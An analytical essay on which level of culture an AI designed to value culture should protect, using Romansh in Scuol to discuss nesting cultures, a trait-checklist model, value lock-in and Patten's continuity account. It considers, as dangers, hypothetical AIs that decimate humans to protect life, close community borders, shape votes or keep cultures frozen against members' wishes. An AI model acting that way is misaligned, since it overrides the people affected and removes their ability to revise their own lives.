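# Choosing the level of culture that an AI should value

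## What would it mean for an AI to value a culture, and why must someone choose a level?

Anthropologists use "culture" to mean the ways of thinking, feeling and behaving that a group of people share socially, including their language, manners, beliefs and way of building houses. Many people consider it a loss when a culture disappears, even if nobody dies. An engineer could try to build that concern into an AI, so that a very capable system would work to keep cultures alive for their own sake. But a village and a nation each have a culture, so the engineer must first choose which level of culture the system should try to preserve.

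A single person can belong to many cultures that an AI might value, as the Romansh speakers of Switzerland show. Romansh descends from Latin, as French and Italian do, and its home is the eastern mountain canton of Graubünden. The Federal Statistical Office's *Languages* (2025) lists it as a main language of 0.5% of the population. Suppose one of these speakers lives in Scuol, in the Lower Engadine valley, and goes to the Reformed church there. How many cultures does she belong to?

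The smallest level is the village. *Romansh Facts & Figures* (Gross 2004) counts dozens of local dialects, and Clau Solèr, a professor of Romansh, told Bernard Léchot of Swissinfo that people identify more with their home town and its spoken language. The next level is the idiom, a regional written form. There are five idioms (Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter and Vallader), and hers is Vallader. They differ enough that, according to Gross, a person from the Engadine and a person from Surselva, at the western end of the territory, need practice before they can converse in Romansh without switching to German. The third level is the whole Romansh language community, which *Regional or minority languages* (Gabriel and Schaniel) puts at between 40,000 and 45,000 speakers. She is also Swiss, and part of a wider European culture in which Romansh has relatives from Portugal to Romania.

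Different things hold the group together at each level. People in the village share a way of speaking, and people who use the idiom share a way of writing. A single language can't unite Switzerland, which has four national ones, and Gross locates Swiss identity in shared political convictions instead. Her church doesn't fit any of these levels, because it has members in German-speaking valleys and few in some Romansh ones.

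### Following a culture, speaking for its members, and valuing it

An AI dealing with Scuol could do three different things. It could follow the local norms, by greeting people in Vallader and observing the village's manners. It could represent the villagers' opinions, such as by predicting how they would vote on a new ski lift. Or it could care that the culture itself survives, and use whatever powers it has to ensure that people still live that way in a century.

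Following local norms, representing opinions and valuing the culture lead to different responses when the villagers want something that would end the culture. If the parents of Scuol agreed, freely and without regret, to bring up their children in German, a system that follows local norms would switch to German too. A system that represents opinions would correctly report that the village is content. A system that values the culture would count the change as a loss and have a reason to act, perhaps by offering Romansh lessons or arguing with the parents, although that reason need not outweigh the parents' wishes.

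An AI values a culture, in the sense used here, if its objective includes the culture's continued existence as an end. Other things being equal, it ranks a future with the culture above one without it, even if nobody's income or comfort depends on the difference. This definition does not require the AI to feel anything.

The problem of levels is most serious for an AI that is supposed to prevent a loss. An AI that follows norms or predicts a vote can identify the relevant group, at least roughly, from the people it is dealing with. But before an AI can try to prevent a loss, someone must say what the parents of Scuol would be giving up: the speech of one village, a share of Vallader, or a share of Romansh.

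### A rule for protecting culture

Eray Özkural's *Godseed* (2014) includes an objective of this kind. Özkural, an AI researcher, thinks it improbable that a misprogrammed AI would destroy the world, as is commonly feared. He asks what goals one might give a fully autonomous system, far more intelligent than people, if those goals did not centre on human wishes. He discusses eleven "meta-rules", or top-level goals, and tries to order them from least to most dangerous. The first is "preserve and pervade life and culture throughout the universe", which requires the AI to prevent the eradication of life and allow as much variety of life and culture as it can. Özkural later calls it the best rule so far because it combines two goals, while most of the others have one.

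He sees that "culture" needs a definition, and he starts from the amount of interesting information that a society produces. The scope of the rule then depends on what counts as interesting. If any novel information qualifies, the rule could cover all human cultural output, including the songs and fables of Scuol. If only useful science (information that improves predictions) and technological designs qualify, he acknowledges that this seriously limits what the AI "loves". It would exclude the songs and presumably Vallader too.

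Özkural also admits that an AI that values interesting information might encourage technological societies rather than "primitive" ones. He says this about the general definition, before he separates the two readings, but it applies most strongly to the second, under which a society without laboratories or engineers produces almost nothing that counts.

Özkural warns that such an AI would serve nobody, and that if humans threatened the Earth's biosphere it would intervene and "perhaps decimate humans to heal the earth". His warning concerns the half of the rule about life. He does not extend it to culture, but the reasoning carries over fairly easily, because a group whose expansion crowds out other cultures threatens cultural variety roughly as humanity threatens the biosphere in his example. Which group that is depends on the level. If the units are languages, German is crowding out Romansh,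 but if they are idioms, the threat could be the common written Romansh that some speakers want and others resist. A system strong enough to act on such findings could also keep cultures fixed long after their members wanted to change them, a danger called value lock-in.

Neither the rule nor either definition specifies the level. "A society" could mean the village of Scuol or all of Switzerland. This omission is a little surprising, because Özkural addresses similar gaps elsewhere. For life, he suggests that a physical definition of self-organising systems might serve as a universal "life detector", and he lets the designer decide whether biological life should rank above artificial life. For minds, he notices that an AI told to maximise the number of free minds could fill the universe with identical small ones, and he proposes requiring variety to prevent this. A rule that rewards cultural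 variety has a similar loophole, because an AI that counted each village as a culture could found a thousand near-copies of Scuol and count each as new. Özkural doesn't propose a way to detect cultures or say when two groups differ enough to count separately.

An AI could not choose a level of culture from the principle that diverse populations adapt better than uniform ones alone. Özkural expects a highly intelligent system to infer this principle from biology and a general theory of evolution, and a defender could answer that such a system would also work out the level for itself. But five idioms and four national languages are both forms of diversity, so the principle doesn't determine which to count.

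### Nesting, cross-cutting and partition

The level, or grain, of a culture is the scale at which one sorts people into groups, from fine (a village) to coarse (a civilisation). The memberships of the woman in Scuol, from fine to coarse, look like this:

Scuol → Vallader → Romansh → Switzerland → Europe

Each arrow means that one culture lies wholly inside a larger one, a relation called nesting. If all cultures nested, a person's village would determine every larger culture she belonged to, and choosing a level would mean choosing how far along the line to stop.

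The Reformed church forms a second line, which crosses the first at Scuol. It runs from there into the Prättigau, a German-speaking valley, and largely misses Surselva, where people speak Romansh but are mostly Catholic. According to the map for about 1640 in *Konfessionen*, the Prättigau is Reformed because the Counter-Reformation failed there, as it did in the Lower Engadine. Each commune could pick its own priest, and therefore its own confession, under an arrangement that *Confessioni religiose* dates to the 1520s. Religious borders therefore did not have to follow language borders. A culture whose members are spread over several others in this way is a cross-cutting culture.

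People in the same profession also share culture across countries. In *Culture*, an encyclopedia entry on the anthropology of the subject, Brumann (2026) describes architects in Kyoto who renovate the city's old wooden houses using the same computer-aided design and structural calculations as their colleagues around the world. Urban planners in Kyoto knew more about German planning law than Brumann, who is German. He concludes that a truly "mono-cultural individual" has become almost impossible to find.

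Counting cultures is easiest with a partition, a division of people into groups so that each person belongs to exactly one. The groups add up to the whole population, and when levels nest, each coarse group is a merger of finer ones. But divisions by language and by church can cut across each other, so that neither can be formed by merging the other's groups. The designer must then either prefer one division or use finer groups, such as Reformed Romansh speakers and Catholic Romansh speakers, and end up protecting combinations that their own members may not think of as cultures at all.

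Assigning each person to a single group can also leave people out. The Swiss census of 2000 asked for the language in which a person thinks and which they know best, and allowed only one answer. This gave a count of 35,095 Romansh speakers. The census also asked which languages people regularly spoke at home, at school or at work, and allowed several answers. Adding those replies brings the figure to 60,816. Gross explains that practically all Romansh speakers are at least bilingual, and many felt obliged to name German. An AI that relied only on the first question would have missed more than 25,000 of the people whose culture it was supposed to look after.

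Even the line of arrows simplifies the facts. According to Gabriel and Schaniel, more than half of all Romansh speakers live outside the language's ancestral territory, so a family in Zurich can belong to the Romansh-speaking community without belonging to any Romansh village. Gross also maps communes where people speak the dialects of central Graubünden but write in Sursilvan or Puter, so these communes belong to one culture by speech and another by writing.

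### Why "culture in general" does not avoid the choice

Someone has to choose which level of culture an AI should value, because an AI that protects something has to be able to tell when that thing is being lost. Recognizing a loss means identifying a particular thing that existed before and has since disappeared or diminished. An instruction to value culture in general doesn't specify what that thing is.

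Whether a culture is shrinking can depend on the level at which it is measured. Swissinfo's *Romansh-speaking Switzerland loses two municipalities* reports that the Federal Statistical Office recently moved Surses and Muntogna da Schons from Romansh-speaking to German-speaking Switzerland. The office says the number of speakers, about 40,000, has remained stable for decades. Romansh culture has therefore shrunk if the unit is the Romansh-speaking municipality, but not if it is the body of speakers. An AI with "culture in general" as its goal could not tell from these figures whether to be alarmed.

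Özkural's first definition looks like a way out, since it measures information and information seems to come without borders. Gross's handbook happens to contain a good test. It gives the fable of the fox and the crow in all five idioms. When the fox flatters the bird ("How handsome you are!"), the Puter text has "Chel bel cha tü est!", the Vallader text "Che bel cha tü est!" and the Sursilvan text "Tgei bi che ti eis!". Is that one piece of cultural information or five? The Vallader sentence adds a single missing letter to what the Puter sentence already contains, and by a coarse standard of novelty it adds nothing. By a fine standard each version is new, and each is the only one in which a child of that valley would have heard the story. So the decision about level comes back as a decision about how different two things must be before the second counts as novel. (On the science-only definition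 the fable is worth nothing in any idiom, which at least saves the trouble of counting.)

Treating all of human culture as one thing is still a choice of level, the coarsest available. Brumann notes that anthropologists do use the word "culture" this way, for humanity as a whole as well as for bakers, cyclists or the Japanese. At that level, the end of Romansh would be a change within a culture that still exists. At the opposite extreme, an AI that protected whatever any two people share would have to count every forgotten family joke as a loss.

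Some anthropologists would object to the whole exercise. Brumann recounts that from the 1990s on, critics argued that talk of "cultures" implies sealed, uniform groups, which hardly exist anywhere, and a few wanted to drop the term. Its defenders replied that people do share culture, though unevenly. Most Japanese, for example, greet each other differently from most Italians. Both sides seem partly right, because the sharing is real but the borders between cultures depend a good deal on who draws them. For instance, the division of Romansh into five regional written languages became established only by the middle of the twentieth century, according to Grünert (2024), in *Rätoromanisch*. An AI that counted the written idioms some generations earlier might have correctly reached a different total.

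The designer is therefore responsible for the choice of units, which raises three questions. At which level should an AI count cultures? What should it do when helping a culture at one level harms a culture at another? And can facts, mathematics or moral argument settle the answer, or is it ultimately a political decision that someone must have the standing to make?

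## How does the chosen level decide between empty continuity and lock-in?

An AI that values a culture needs a continuity condition, which determines when a later culture counts as the same culture as an earlier one. How strict that condition is depends a good deal on the level of culture at which the designer sets it.

If the designer chooses the coarsest level and tells the AI to make sure that human civilization continues, the AI could meet that goal even if, by 2300, everyone spoke one language and kept one calendar of holidays, and nobody in Scuol or anywhere else remembered a local custom. Almost every future that has people in it would also meet the goal, so the AI would work hard to prevent extinction but have little reason to do anything else.

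Suppose instead that the AI must make sure the way of life in Scuol continues. A new pastor brings a different hymnal, a family arrives from Portugal, and a farmer's daughter comes home from Zurich with a German-speaking husband. Each change takes something away from the way of life that existed when the AI started work. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent each one, and a powerful enough AI could keep doing so for centuries.

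### A culture as a checklist

A toy model gives a feel for how quickly the room for change shrinks. Describe a culture by a list of k traits, such as "children learn Vallader at home", and suppose that any future either keeps or loses each trait. The culture survives if at least 80% of its traits persist. There are 2^k combinations of kept and lost traits, and the model gives all of them equal weight. The share of combinations in which the culture survives is

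share = [C(k, m) + C(k, m + 1) + … + C(k, k)] / 2^k

where m is the smallest whole number that is at least 0.8k, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j traits out of k.

A national culture might have five core traits and survive only if it keeps at least four. Of the 32 possible combinations of kept and lost traits, one keeps all five and five lose exactly one, so the culture survives in six. A regional culture might have ten core traits and a village culture twenty, assuming villagers have more in common with each other than the people of a whole country do.

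| What the AI must preserve | Combinations that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One national culture, 5 traits | 6 of 32 | 18.75% |
| One regional culture, 10 traits | 56 of 1,024 | about 5.5% |
| One village, 20 traits | 6,196 of 1,048,576 | about 0.6% |
| Three villages, 20 separate traits each | | about 2 in 10 million |

The last row requires all three villages to survive. Gross counts dozens of local dialects in Romansh territory. With thirty such villages, fewer than one combination in 10^66 would meet the requirement that all survive.

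The share of combinations that a goal can accept is a rough measure of how much freedom it leaves. An AI that protects the nation can accept nearly a fifth of all combinations, while one that protects a single village can accept only 6 in every 1,000 and has a reason to steer away from the rest.

### Number and thickness

A culture's thickness is the number of traits that must persist for it to count as surviving. The table doesn't separate the effect of thickness from that of level, because the village is smaller than the nation and also has a longer list of traits. If every culture has ten traits, one culture survives in 5.5% of combinations whatever its size, because the formula doesn't include population. Three cultures, each with its own ten traits, all survive in about 0.016% of combinations. So a fine level is restrictive because it contains more cultures to protect, and a long list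 is restrictive at any level.

A coarse goal can therefore be as confining as a fine one. Suppose an AI protects European civilization under a list of forty traits, at least 32 of which must persist. Only about 0.009% of combinations pass, a smaller share than for the three ten-trait cultures, and the restriction applies to hundreds of millions of people instead of the residents of a few valleys. A fine goal can also be nearly empty. Half of all combinations satisfy "somebody in Scuol still speaks some Vallader", and a single elderly speaker in a care home would be enough to meet that goal.

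The equal weighting is the least realistic part of the model, and it matters more than one might expect. Suppose each trait has a 90% chance of surviving each generation, independently of the others, and never returns once lost. After one generation, the village has a 96% chance of passing its test and the nation 92%. The village's longer list makes it safer at this stage, because with twenty traits the losses rarely stray far from the average of 10%, and the test allows losses of up to 20%. But after five generations, each trait has only a 59% chance of having survived, and the village's chance of passing falls to 4%, compared with 32% for the nation. An AI guarding the village might have almost nothing to do at first, then have to intervene more in every generation.

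Traits also depend on each other. If Vallader is lost, so are the songs and sermons in it. In the extreme case, where a village's twenty traits are either all kept or all lost, the village survives in half of the combinations. Neighbouring villages also share traits. If three of them had identical lists and always kept or lost each trait together, protecting all three would be no more restrictive than protecting one. The figure of 2 in 10 million is therefore the strict end of a wide range.

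The model counts every trait equally, so a village could lose Vallader and three of its festivals and still pass by keeping sixteen smaller traits. A list compiled today also can't include traits that develop later. *Culture in the Code* (2026), a paper on what anthropology can contribute to AI, cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that a metric may represent what a value is now but stops it from developing. A checklist of village life has this fault, so the AI would give the villagers of 2126 no credit for any new culture they had developed, however rich.

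### What counts as lock-in

Value lock-in means that values or practices stay fixed for a very long time and nobody can revise them, though definitions vary. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson reports an early definition, the point at which the values that control actions stop changing. Hanson himself worries more about cultures drifting than about cultures freezing.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman at Forethought, defines lock-in differently. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. Global value lock-in occurs when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The paper avoids defining lock-in by whether anyone is able to change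 things, because it's often unclear whose abilities should count. In Scuol, the villagers might keep every legal right to vote for German schools, but if the AI brings up each generation so that it never wants to, the outcome is as settled as if the AI had banned the vote.

They admit that their definition fails to distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the stability of a thoughtful society that has reflected a great deal and is unlikely to change its mind. This distinction matters very much for cultures. Few people would complain if the people of Scuol still spoke Vallader in a thousand years because each generation had wanted to.

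In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers calling a society locked in if its state, "at some level of granularity", very probably persists. If the standard for persistence is too permissive, the definition includes cases that aren't lock-in, but one that is too strict excludes real cases, such as a society stuck in an endless cycle of booms and busts. A designer who sets the continuity test for a culture faces the same difficulty. At the coarsest level, the present world is already locked in to having a human civilization (barring extinction), and people don't object to that.

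No church or empire has managed to freeze a culture, because rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and written instructions don't cover new cases. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could overcome these problems. An institution that runs on AGI could store a detailed specification of its goals in many places, with error correction to keep the copies exact. When a new question came up, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask for its judgment. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

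They claim that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. The claim also assumes that the institution is dominant or has most of the world's powers behind it. They are more confident about storage and defence than about AI systems never drifting from their original values. They think stability for millions of years on Earth would be easiest for a civilization willing to give up growth and new technology. Giving those up would be a serious sacrifice for most goals, but an AI whose job was to keep a village as it is might not see it as a loss.

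### Lock-in that nobody intends

Lock-in could also happen without anyone trying to preserve anything. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the loop in which chatbots learn from their users and users learn from chatbots. In its mathematical model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also consults the adviser, whose view combines everyone's opinions. People treat this view as independent evidence even though it already includes their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The adviser's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the adviser is λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If it is above 1, the group settles on a false answer with certainty. With 100 people, trust of slightly more than 0.1 in each direction is enough to cause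 this.

They then had a language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. Opinions gathered near one end of the scale on all four. Finally, they measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts were in users' messages across about 838,000 real ChatGPT conversations over a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. There was stronger evidence that variety turned downward when a new version replaced an old one, as it did at all three dates they could test. When they followed heavy users individually, the effect was negative on all six of their measures but statistically significant on only two. They call the evidence preliminary, and the models are now several generations old.

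The theorem is about questions with a right answer, which a way of life doesn't have, so only the self-reinforcing loop applies to cultures. The variety measure also pools all users, so it doesn't distinguish between separate communities becoming more similar to each other and members becoming more similar within each community. But Qiu and colleagues remark that giving each user a personal chatbot only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, which matters for the choice of level.

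Cultures enter the mathematics more directly in later work by three researchers at Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people with a personal assistant each. A person's values are a point in a space of 60 dimensions, 40 for values that concern the whole society and 20 for values that matter only in a local group. Conditions drift, and people do better when their values suit current conditions. The assistant pulls its user towards a running average of the user's own past values. If conditions drift at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind them by

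lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and w is how fast the user learns from experience. With their default values of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, a person without an assistant trails conditions by 20 time steps. The default pull of 0.1 doubles this to 40, and a pull of 0.5 makes it 120.

The lag grows if institutions follow public opinion, because people who adapt slowly then also slow the change in the conditions they are adapting to. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If institutions respond at the same rate as people learn, social change runs at half its outside rate without assistants under their formula, a third with the default pull, and a seventh with a pull of 0.5. These assistants only represent their users' values. An AI that valued the culture for its own sake would presumably pull harder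 and do so intentionally.

The same model contains a case of empty continuity. Two groups live under local conditions that favour values of +1 and −1. When people learn mainly from experience, each group stays near its own value. As social influence grows stronger, both move to 0, and the two ways of life disappear. The population average is 0 both before and after, so an AI that watched only the average would not detect the change. Tomašev and colleagues also find that values a developer builds into every assistant have a similar centralising effect, even when social influence is weak. These results come from mathematics and simulation, and nobody has yet tested them on real populations.

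### One lock-in or many

A world could lock in a single culture or thousands of separate ones. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that utopia would consist of many different communities, and asks what could happen to such a world after AGI. He arranges the possibilities in a grid by cultural integrity (how well a community passes on its way of life and resists dilution) and permeability (how easily people and ideas cross its borders).

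Ramsahoye hopes for high integrity with open borders, where communities stay distinct but people can move between them and learn from each other. High integrity with closed borders gives what he calls enclosure, which seals off every community and produces many local lock-ins. Low integrity with open borders allows one culture to spread everywhere. With low integrity and closed borders, communities lose their identity and nothing arrives from outside to renew it.

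An AI's goal would change where the world sits on this grid. An AI that protects villages will try to raise their integrity. If the villages keep losing traits because their borders are open (as they probably will, since people who meet outsiders pick up their habits), the AI also has a reason to close the borders, which moves a world of open communities towards enclosure. An AI that protects human civilization in general has no reason to stop a single culture from taking over. If its goal includes a thick description of that civilization, it may make the takeover permanent.

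Closing the borders does harm even when the threat is real. Aaron Aggarwal, in one part of the paper, calls this the "symmetry problem", because the defences that keep out a conquering culture also trap a community's own members and cut them off from moral criticism. A middle way exists only if defences can be selective, and Aggarwal leaves open whether they can be.

Local lock-ins have historically been fragile. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed firearms while it was isolated and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. They also mention an argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier. A locked-in community can still change as long as some of its members can see what exists outside it. MacAskill points out that future technology might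 make defence so much easier than attack that borders hold indefinitely, which would shield a local lock-in from outside influence for just as long.

Many local lock-ins still seem better than one global lock-in, because the outcome doesn't depend entirely on one set of values. But this doesn't help a person who lives in one of the bad communities. Even if every community were good and everybody happened to live in the one they preferred, Ramsahoye would call the result only moderately good, since nobody could move.

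### Fixing the list of cultures

A third kind of lock-in can occur if the AI fixes the list of cultures, even if borders are open and every culture may change as it likes. Suppose the AI must ensure that each of the five Romansh idioms continues, but sets no limit on how much any of them changes. The speakers of Puter and Vallader might decide to merge their written languages, which are already very close. All their stories and songs could survive the merger, but the list would shrink from five to four, so the AI would have a reason to oppose it. There are 52 ways to group five idioms into cultures, from five separate ones to a single Romansh, and a fixed list permits only one of them.

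A fixed list of cultures can also exclude new ones. A list from 1850 might have left out some of the five written idioms, and an AI that worked from it would have had no reason to accommodate them. Ramsahoye recognizes part of this danger. He wants dissatisfied groups to have a secure way to found new communities, and notes that existing states own nearly all the land where they could do so. He also describes "perpetual pluralism", a condition in which cultures persist side by side forever without any process that improves the selection. He objects that bad cultures would stay on the list forever, but the exclusion of good new cultures is at least as serious a problem.

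### Can the designer loosen the goal?

The simplest remedy is a looser threshold. If a village needs to keep only 60% of its twenty traits, it survives in 25% of combinations instead of 0.6%. With a 50% threshold, the level of a single culture hardly matters, because the village survives in 59% of combinations, the nation in 50% and the region in 62%. The number of cultures still matters, because three villages all survive in only about 20% of combinations.

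The designer gives up content, because at 50% Scuol could lose its language, its church and eight other things and the AI would still count it as Scuol. The threshold also makes the AI's response change abruptly, from indifference to the first ten losses to strong opposition to the eleventh. A graded score, which falls a little with each loss, would avoid this abrupt change, but it would again give the AI a reason to resist every change, although a weaker one that other goals could more easily outweigh.

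Another approach is to limit how fast a culture may change, but not how much. Suppose a village may replace at most four of its twenty traits in a generation. Each generation then keeps at least 80% of its parents' traits, but after five generations none of the original traits need remain. If the AI compares each generation with its parents, a speed limit eventually permits any change, and if it compares each generation with the founders, the problem of lock-in returns. A speed limit also slows good changes as much as bad ones. Ramsahoye mentions the ban on burning widows in India as a case in which outside influence ended a moral catastrophe, and it's hard to see why that change should have been delayed.

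Tomašev and colleagues suggest an adaptive limit. The assistant's pull on its user weakens when the user's values fit current conditions badly, and recovers once the user has adapted. In a simulated shock, an assistant with a fixed pull of 0.8 kept its user stuck with obsolete values, while one with an adaptive pull allowed the user to change. The assistant also had to update its model of the user faster, or it would pull the user back to the old values afterwards.

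This works well for a person who wants to keep up with the times, but less well for a culture that someone values for its own sake. The conditions around Scuol favour German because the jobs and television are in German. An adaptive limit would treat Vallader as a poor fit for these conditions and relax its protection just when the pressure on the language was greatest. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that usefulness may not capture what people value, and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity.

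The most promising remedy is to protect a culture's ability to continue without requiring that it does. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas defends something like this for democratic states, according to a summary in the collection *Multiculturalism*. He argues that minorities should have equal rights to coexist with the majority, through individual rights to associate freely and not to suffer discrimination. These rights don't guarantee that any culture survives. He thinks preserving cultures as if they were endangered species robs them of vitality and their members of the freedom to revise or reject what they have inherited.

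The philosopher David Ingram partly disagrees with Habermas. In *Critical Theory and the Struggle for Recognition* (2017), he argues that Habermas separates protection against discrimination too sharply from preservation, and that a group may legitimately preserve its identity as long as members are free to leave. An AI that followed Ingram could do more for Scuol than one that followed Habermas. For instance, it might help the village keep Romansh as its school's language, provided that families could move to Chur.

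Ingram's condition is easier to meet at finer levels. A person who leaves a village loses a few friends and a familiar street, and a villager who moves to Zurich can still belong to the Romansh-speaking community. Leaving a nation is much harder, and a person who wants to leave human civilization has nowhere to go. So a right to exit can make a good deal of preservation acceptable at fine levels, but almost none at the coarsest. This partly reverses the result from the trait model, in which protecting many small cultures was the most restrictive choice.

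With this remedy, however, the AI protects only the culture's ability to continue and no longer values the culture as an end. It is indifferent if all the villagers drop Vallader, as long as they could have kept it. A designer who finds the loss of a language regrettable in itself, even when people choose it freely, could add a mild preference for survival. The AI could then offer lessons and argue for keeping the language, but never override a decision. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose a similar structure for institutions, which might resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But a persuasive AI can influence the votes and the reflection too.

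There is also a practical problem, because an ability that nobody uses tends to disappear. If all the parents of Scuol freely choose to bring up their children in German, the grandchildren can't simply choose Vallader, since nobody at home can teach it to them. AI could reduce this problem, because a system that spoke perfect Vallader could still teach it centuries later. But it's unclear whether children who learned the language from a machine, long after the last native speaker had died, would be continuing the culture of Scuol or reconstructing it. On the political philosopher Alan Patten's social lineage account, for example, a culture continues while its members control the upbringing of their successors, and in this case no members would be left to do so.

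## Can continuity be defined by who passes a culture on, rather than by what stays the same?

A checklist of traits has a problem even before a culture changes, because the culture's members don't all share the same traits. Some people in Scuol never go to church, and some people in Zurich sing the same songs as people in Scuol. In *Rethinking Culture*, Patten (2011) considers a threshold much like the trait model's, under which people share a culture if they hold enough beliefs and values from a long list. A high threshold would exclude many members, and a low one would include many outsiders. He doubts that any combination of list and threshold would pick out the right people in most cases.

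Patten tries to defend the idea of distinct cultures against a dilemma. If a culture consists of traits shared by all its members and nobody else (a view called essentialism), hardly any of the groups that people call cultures qualify. If it doesn't, defenders of minority rights seem to have no way to count cultures, or to tell a changed culture from one that has disappeared. Patten's solution is to identify a culture by who brought its members up rather than by what those members came to believe.

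### From choice to control

Patten starts from the philosopher Will Kymlicka's suggestion that a culture may change through its members' own choices, but its survival is at risk when outsiders make the choices. This can't be the whole difference between change and loss, because members' own choices can also end their culture. Patten's example is Misael, a Machiguenga man from a remote part of the Peruvian Amazon, whose story he takes from the ecologist John Terborgh. Misael was legendary in his village for his skill with a bow and arrow. He moved his family to Boca Manu, a Spanish-speaking river port, because the school there was better, though he could find only menial work there.

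Terborgh concluded that a culture was being lost, and listed the skills and ways of thinking that Misael's children would never acquire. His critics Yu and Shepard replied that contact with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries and rubber companies had changed the Machiguenga again and again. Patten thinks Terborgh was right about the loss but wrong about the reason. In Patten's view, the culture is being lost because the Machiguenga will no longer be the people who bring up Misael's children.

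On Patten's account, a culture therefore continues to the extent that its existing members control the socialization of some group of successors, who may be their own children or immigrants. Socialization covers everything that shapes people's beliefs and values, including families, schools, workplaces, government, the media and language. A culture is lost when it has no such successors, whether its members gave up control or somebody took it from them.

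The members of a culture count as controlling an institution if they hold most of its key positions, "and/or" if most of the other participants have already had some upbringing in that culture elsewhere, such as at home. For a school, this depends on the teachers, the decision-makers and the pupils' families.

Patten then uses the same idea to define what makes a culture distinct. People share a culture to the extent that they have all been subject to a set of formative conditions that differ from those imposed on others. He compares this to how many biologists define a species, as a line of descent reproductively isolated from others, without requiring any particular trait. Members of a culture need not agree, just as siblings can respond to the same upbringing in opposite ways.

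### Changing everything and continuing

French-speaking Quebec transformed its values and institutions during the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s. Patten counts this as continuity because French-speaking Quebecers raised the generation that made the changes, and that generation raised the next. He later adds the examples of the Pueblo and, in part, the Irish, who abandoned their languages but remained distinct cultures.

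So in principle, Scuol could lose all twenty traits on its checklist and still continue, as long as villagers brought up each new generation. An AI with this goal would have no reason to object to a new hymnal. It could also welcome the family from Portugal, whose children would become successors by growing up among the village's children. This removes much of the lock-in that comes from protecting a small culture by a long list of traits.

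But the AI would have other reasons to interfere. It would want Misael to stay in his village, and it might see a better school in the next town as a threat. Members could change any belief or practice except the arrangement by which they bring up their successors. This is a milder form of lock-in, but it could be a serious burden on a parent who wants to leave.

It is also unclear what would happen if the parents of Scuol freely decided to bring up their children in German. If the same parents, teachers and pastors went on raising the children, the village might resemble the Irish case. But German would also expose the children to media that a much larger population controls, so the switch could be only a change at first and start to become a loss a decade later.

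This account gives little protection to people who love a particular feature of their culture. Patten admits that some of the rituals Misael values may disappear even if Machiguenga culture survives. He argues that a Machiguenga upbringing will produce those rituals more reliably than one in Boca Manu, which is probably true but doesn't guarantee that they will survive. A designer who wants Vallader to survive for its own sake should give the AI a goal specifically about Vallader.

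Patten does accept that a culture may appear to die out and later be revived by people who have no living members to learn from, and who instead learn from the language, texts and practices that an earlier generation left behind. So children who learned Vallader after the last native speaker had died might revive the culture.

### Booth's objections

Booth (2013) argues in *Maîtres Chez Nous* that Patten's account fails to escape essentialism, fails to meet liberal moral standards, and can't support the claims of communities that a larger state absorbed against their will. Patten (2013) replies to each charge in *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values*.

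Booth thinks the account is circular because one must already know what a culture is to tell whether the people in control belong to it. He therefore says it "seems not so much an alternative to essentialism as a variant of it". He points out that religious communities prepare children for a Bar Mitzvah or a Catholic confirmation because they already regard those children as their own. Similarly, Gabriel Conroy's refusal to learn Irish in James Joyce's story "The Dead" is jarring only because he is already Irish.

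Patten answers that these are observations about causes. A strong sense of "us" makes people more likely to pass their culture on, but his claim is about what continuity consists of. It doesn't require anyone to identify the successors in advance. For example, American schools, workplaces and television socialize a family of Somali immigrants as Americans, although nobody considered them American before they arrived.

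This seems to defeat the objection that Patten secretly relies on traits, but a smaller version of it remains a practical problem for an AI. To tell whether members of Scuol's culture control the school, the AI must know whether each teacher is a member. That depends on whether members raised the teacher, and their membership depends on who raised them. Somebody has to pick out a group to start the chain. They can do so by shared formative conditions rather than a list of traits, but the villagers, the Romansh speakers and the Swiss each have some formative conditions in common, so more than one group would qualify.

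Booth objects on moral grounds, asking why it should matter that a culture persists as "ours" and whether Patten ranks induction into a tradition above liberal citizenship. He also notes that an authoritarian elite could control a population's upbringing, which would count as continuity but hardly seems valuable.

Patten denies the ranking, because all the other forms of belonging depend on a just political community to protect them. He says continuity matters to people because they would face discrimination or lack the right language in another culture, or because they are attached to the one that formed them. He argues that liberal states owe people a fair opportunity to pursue the ends they already have, which requires treating their cultures even-handedly, but he claims no general right to cultural preservation. Other principles can outweigh continuity when a culture is authoritarian,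 and a state may try to liberalize such a culture. But it should do so without absorbing the whole group, since even an illiberal culture includes a language, a cuisine and everyday customs that its members may reasonably want to keep.

That is a reasonable answer for a theory about what states owe to people. But it doesn't work for an AI that values a culture as an end, because such an AI cares about continuity even when no person's opportunities depend on it. It would see some value in the elite's control over its people, and only its other goals could stop it from helping the elite. So Booth's worry about authoritarian control still applies to such an AI.

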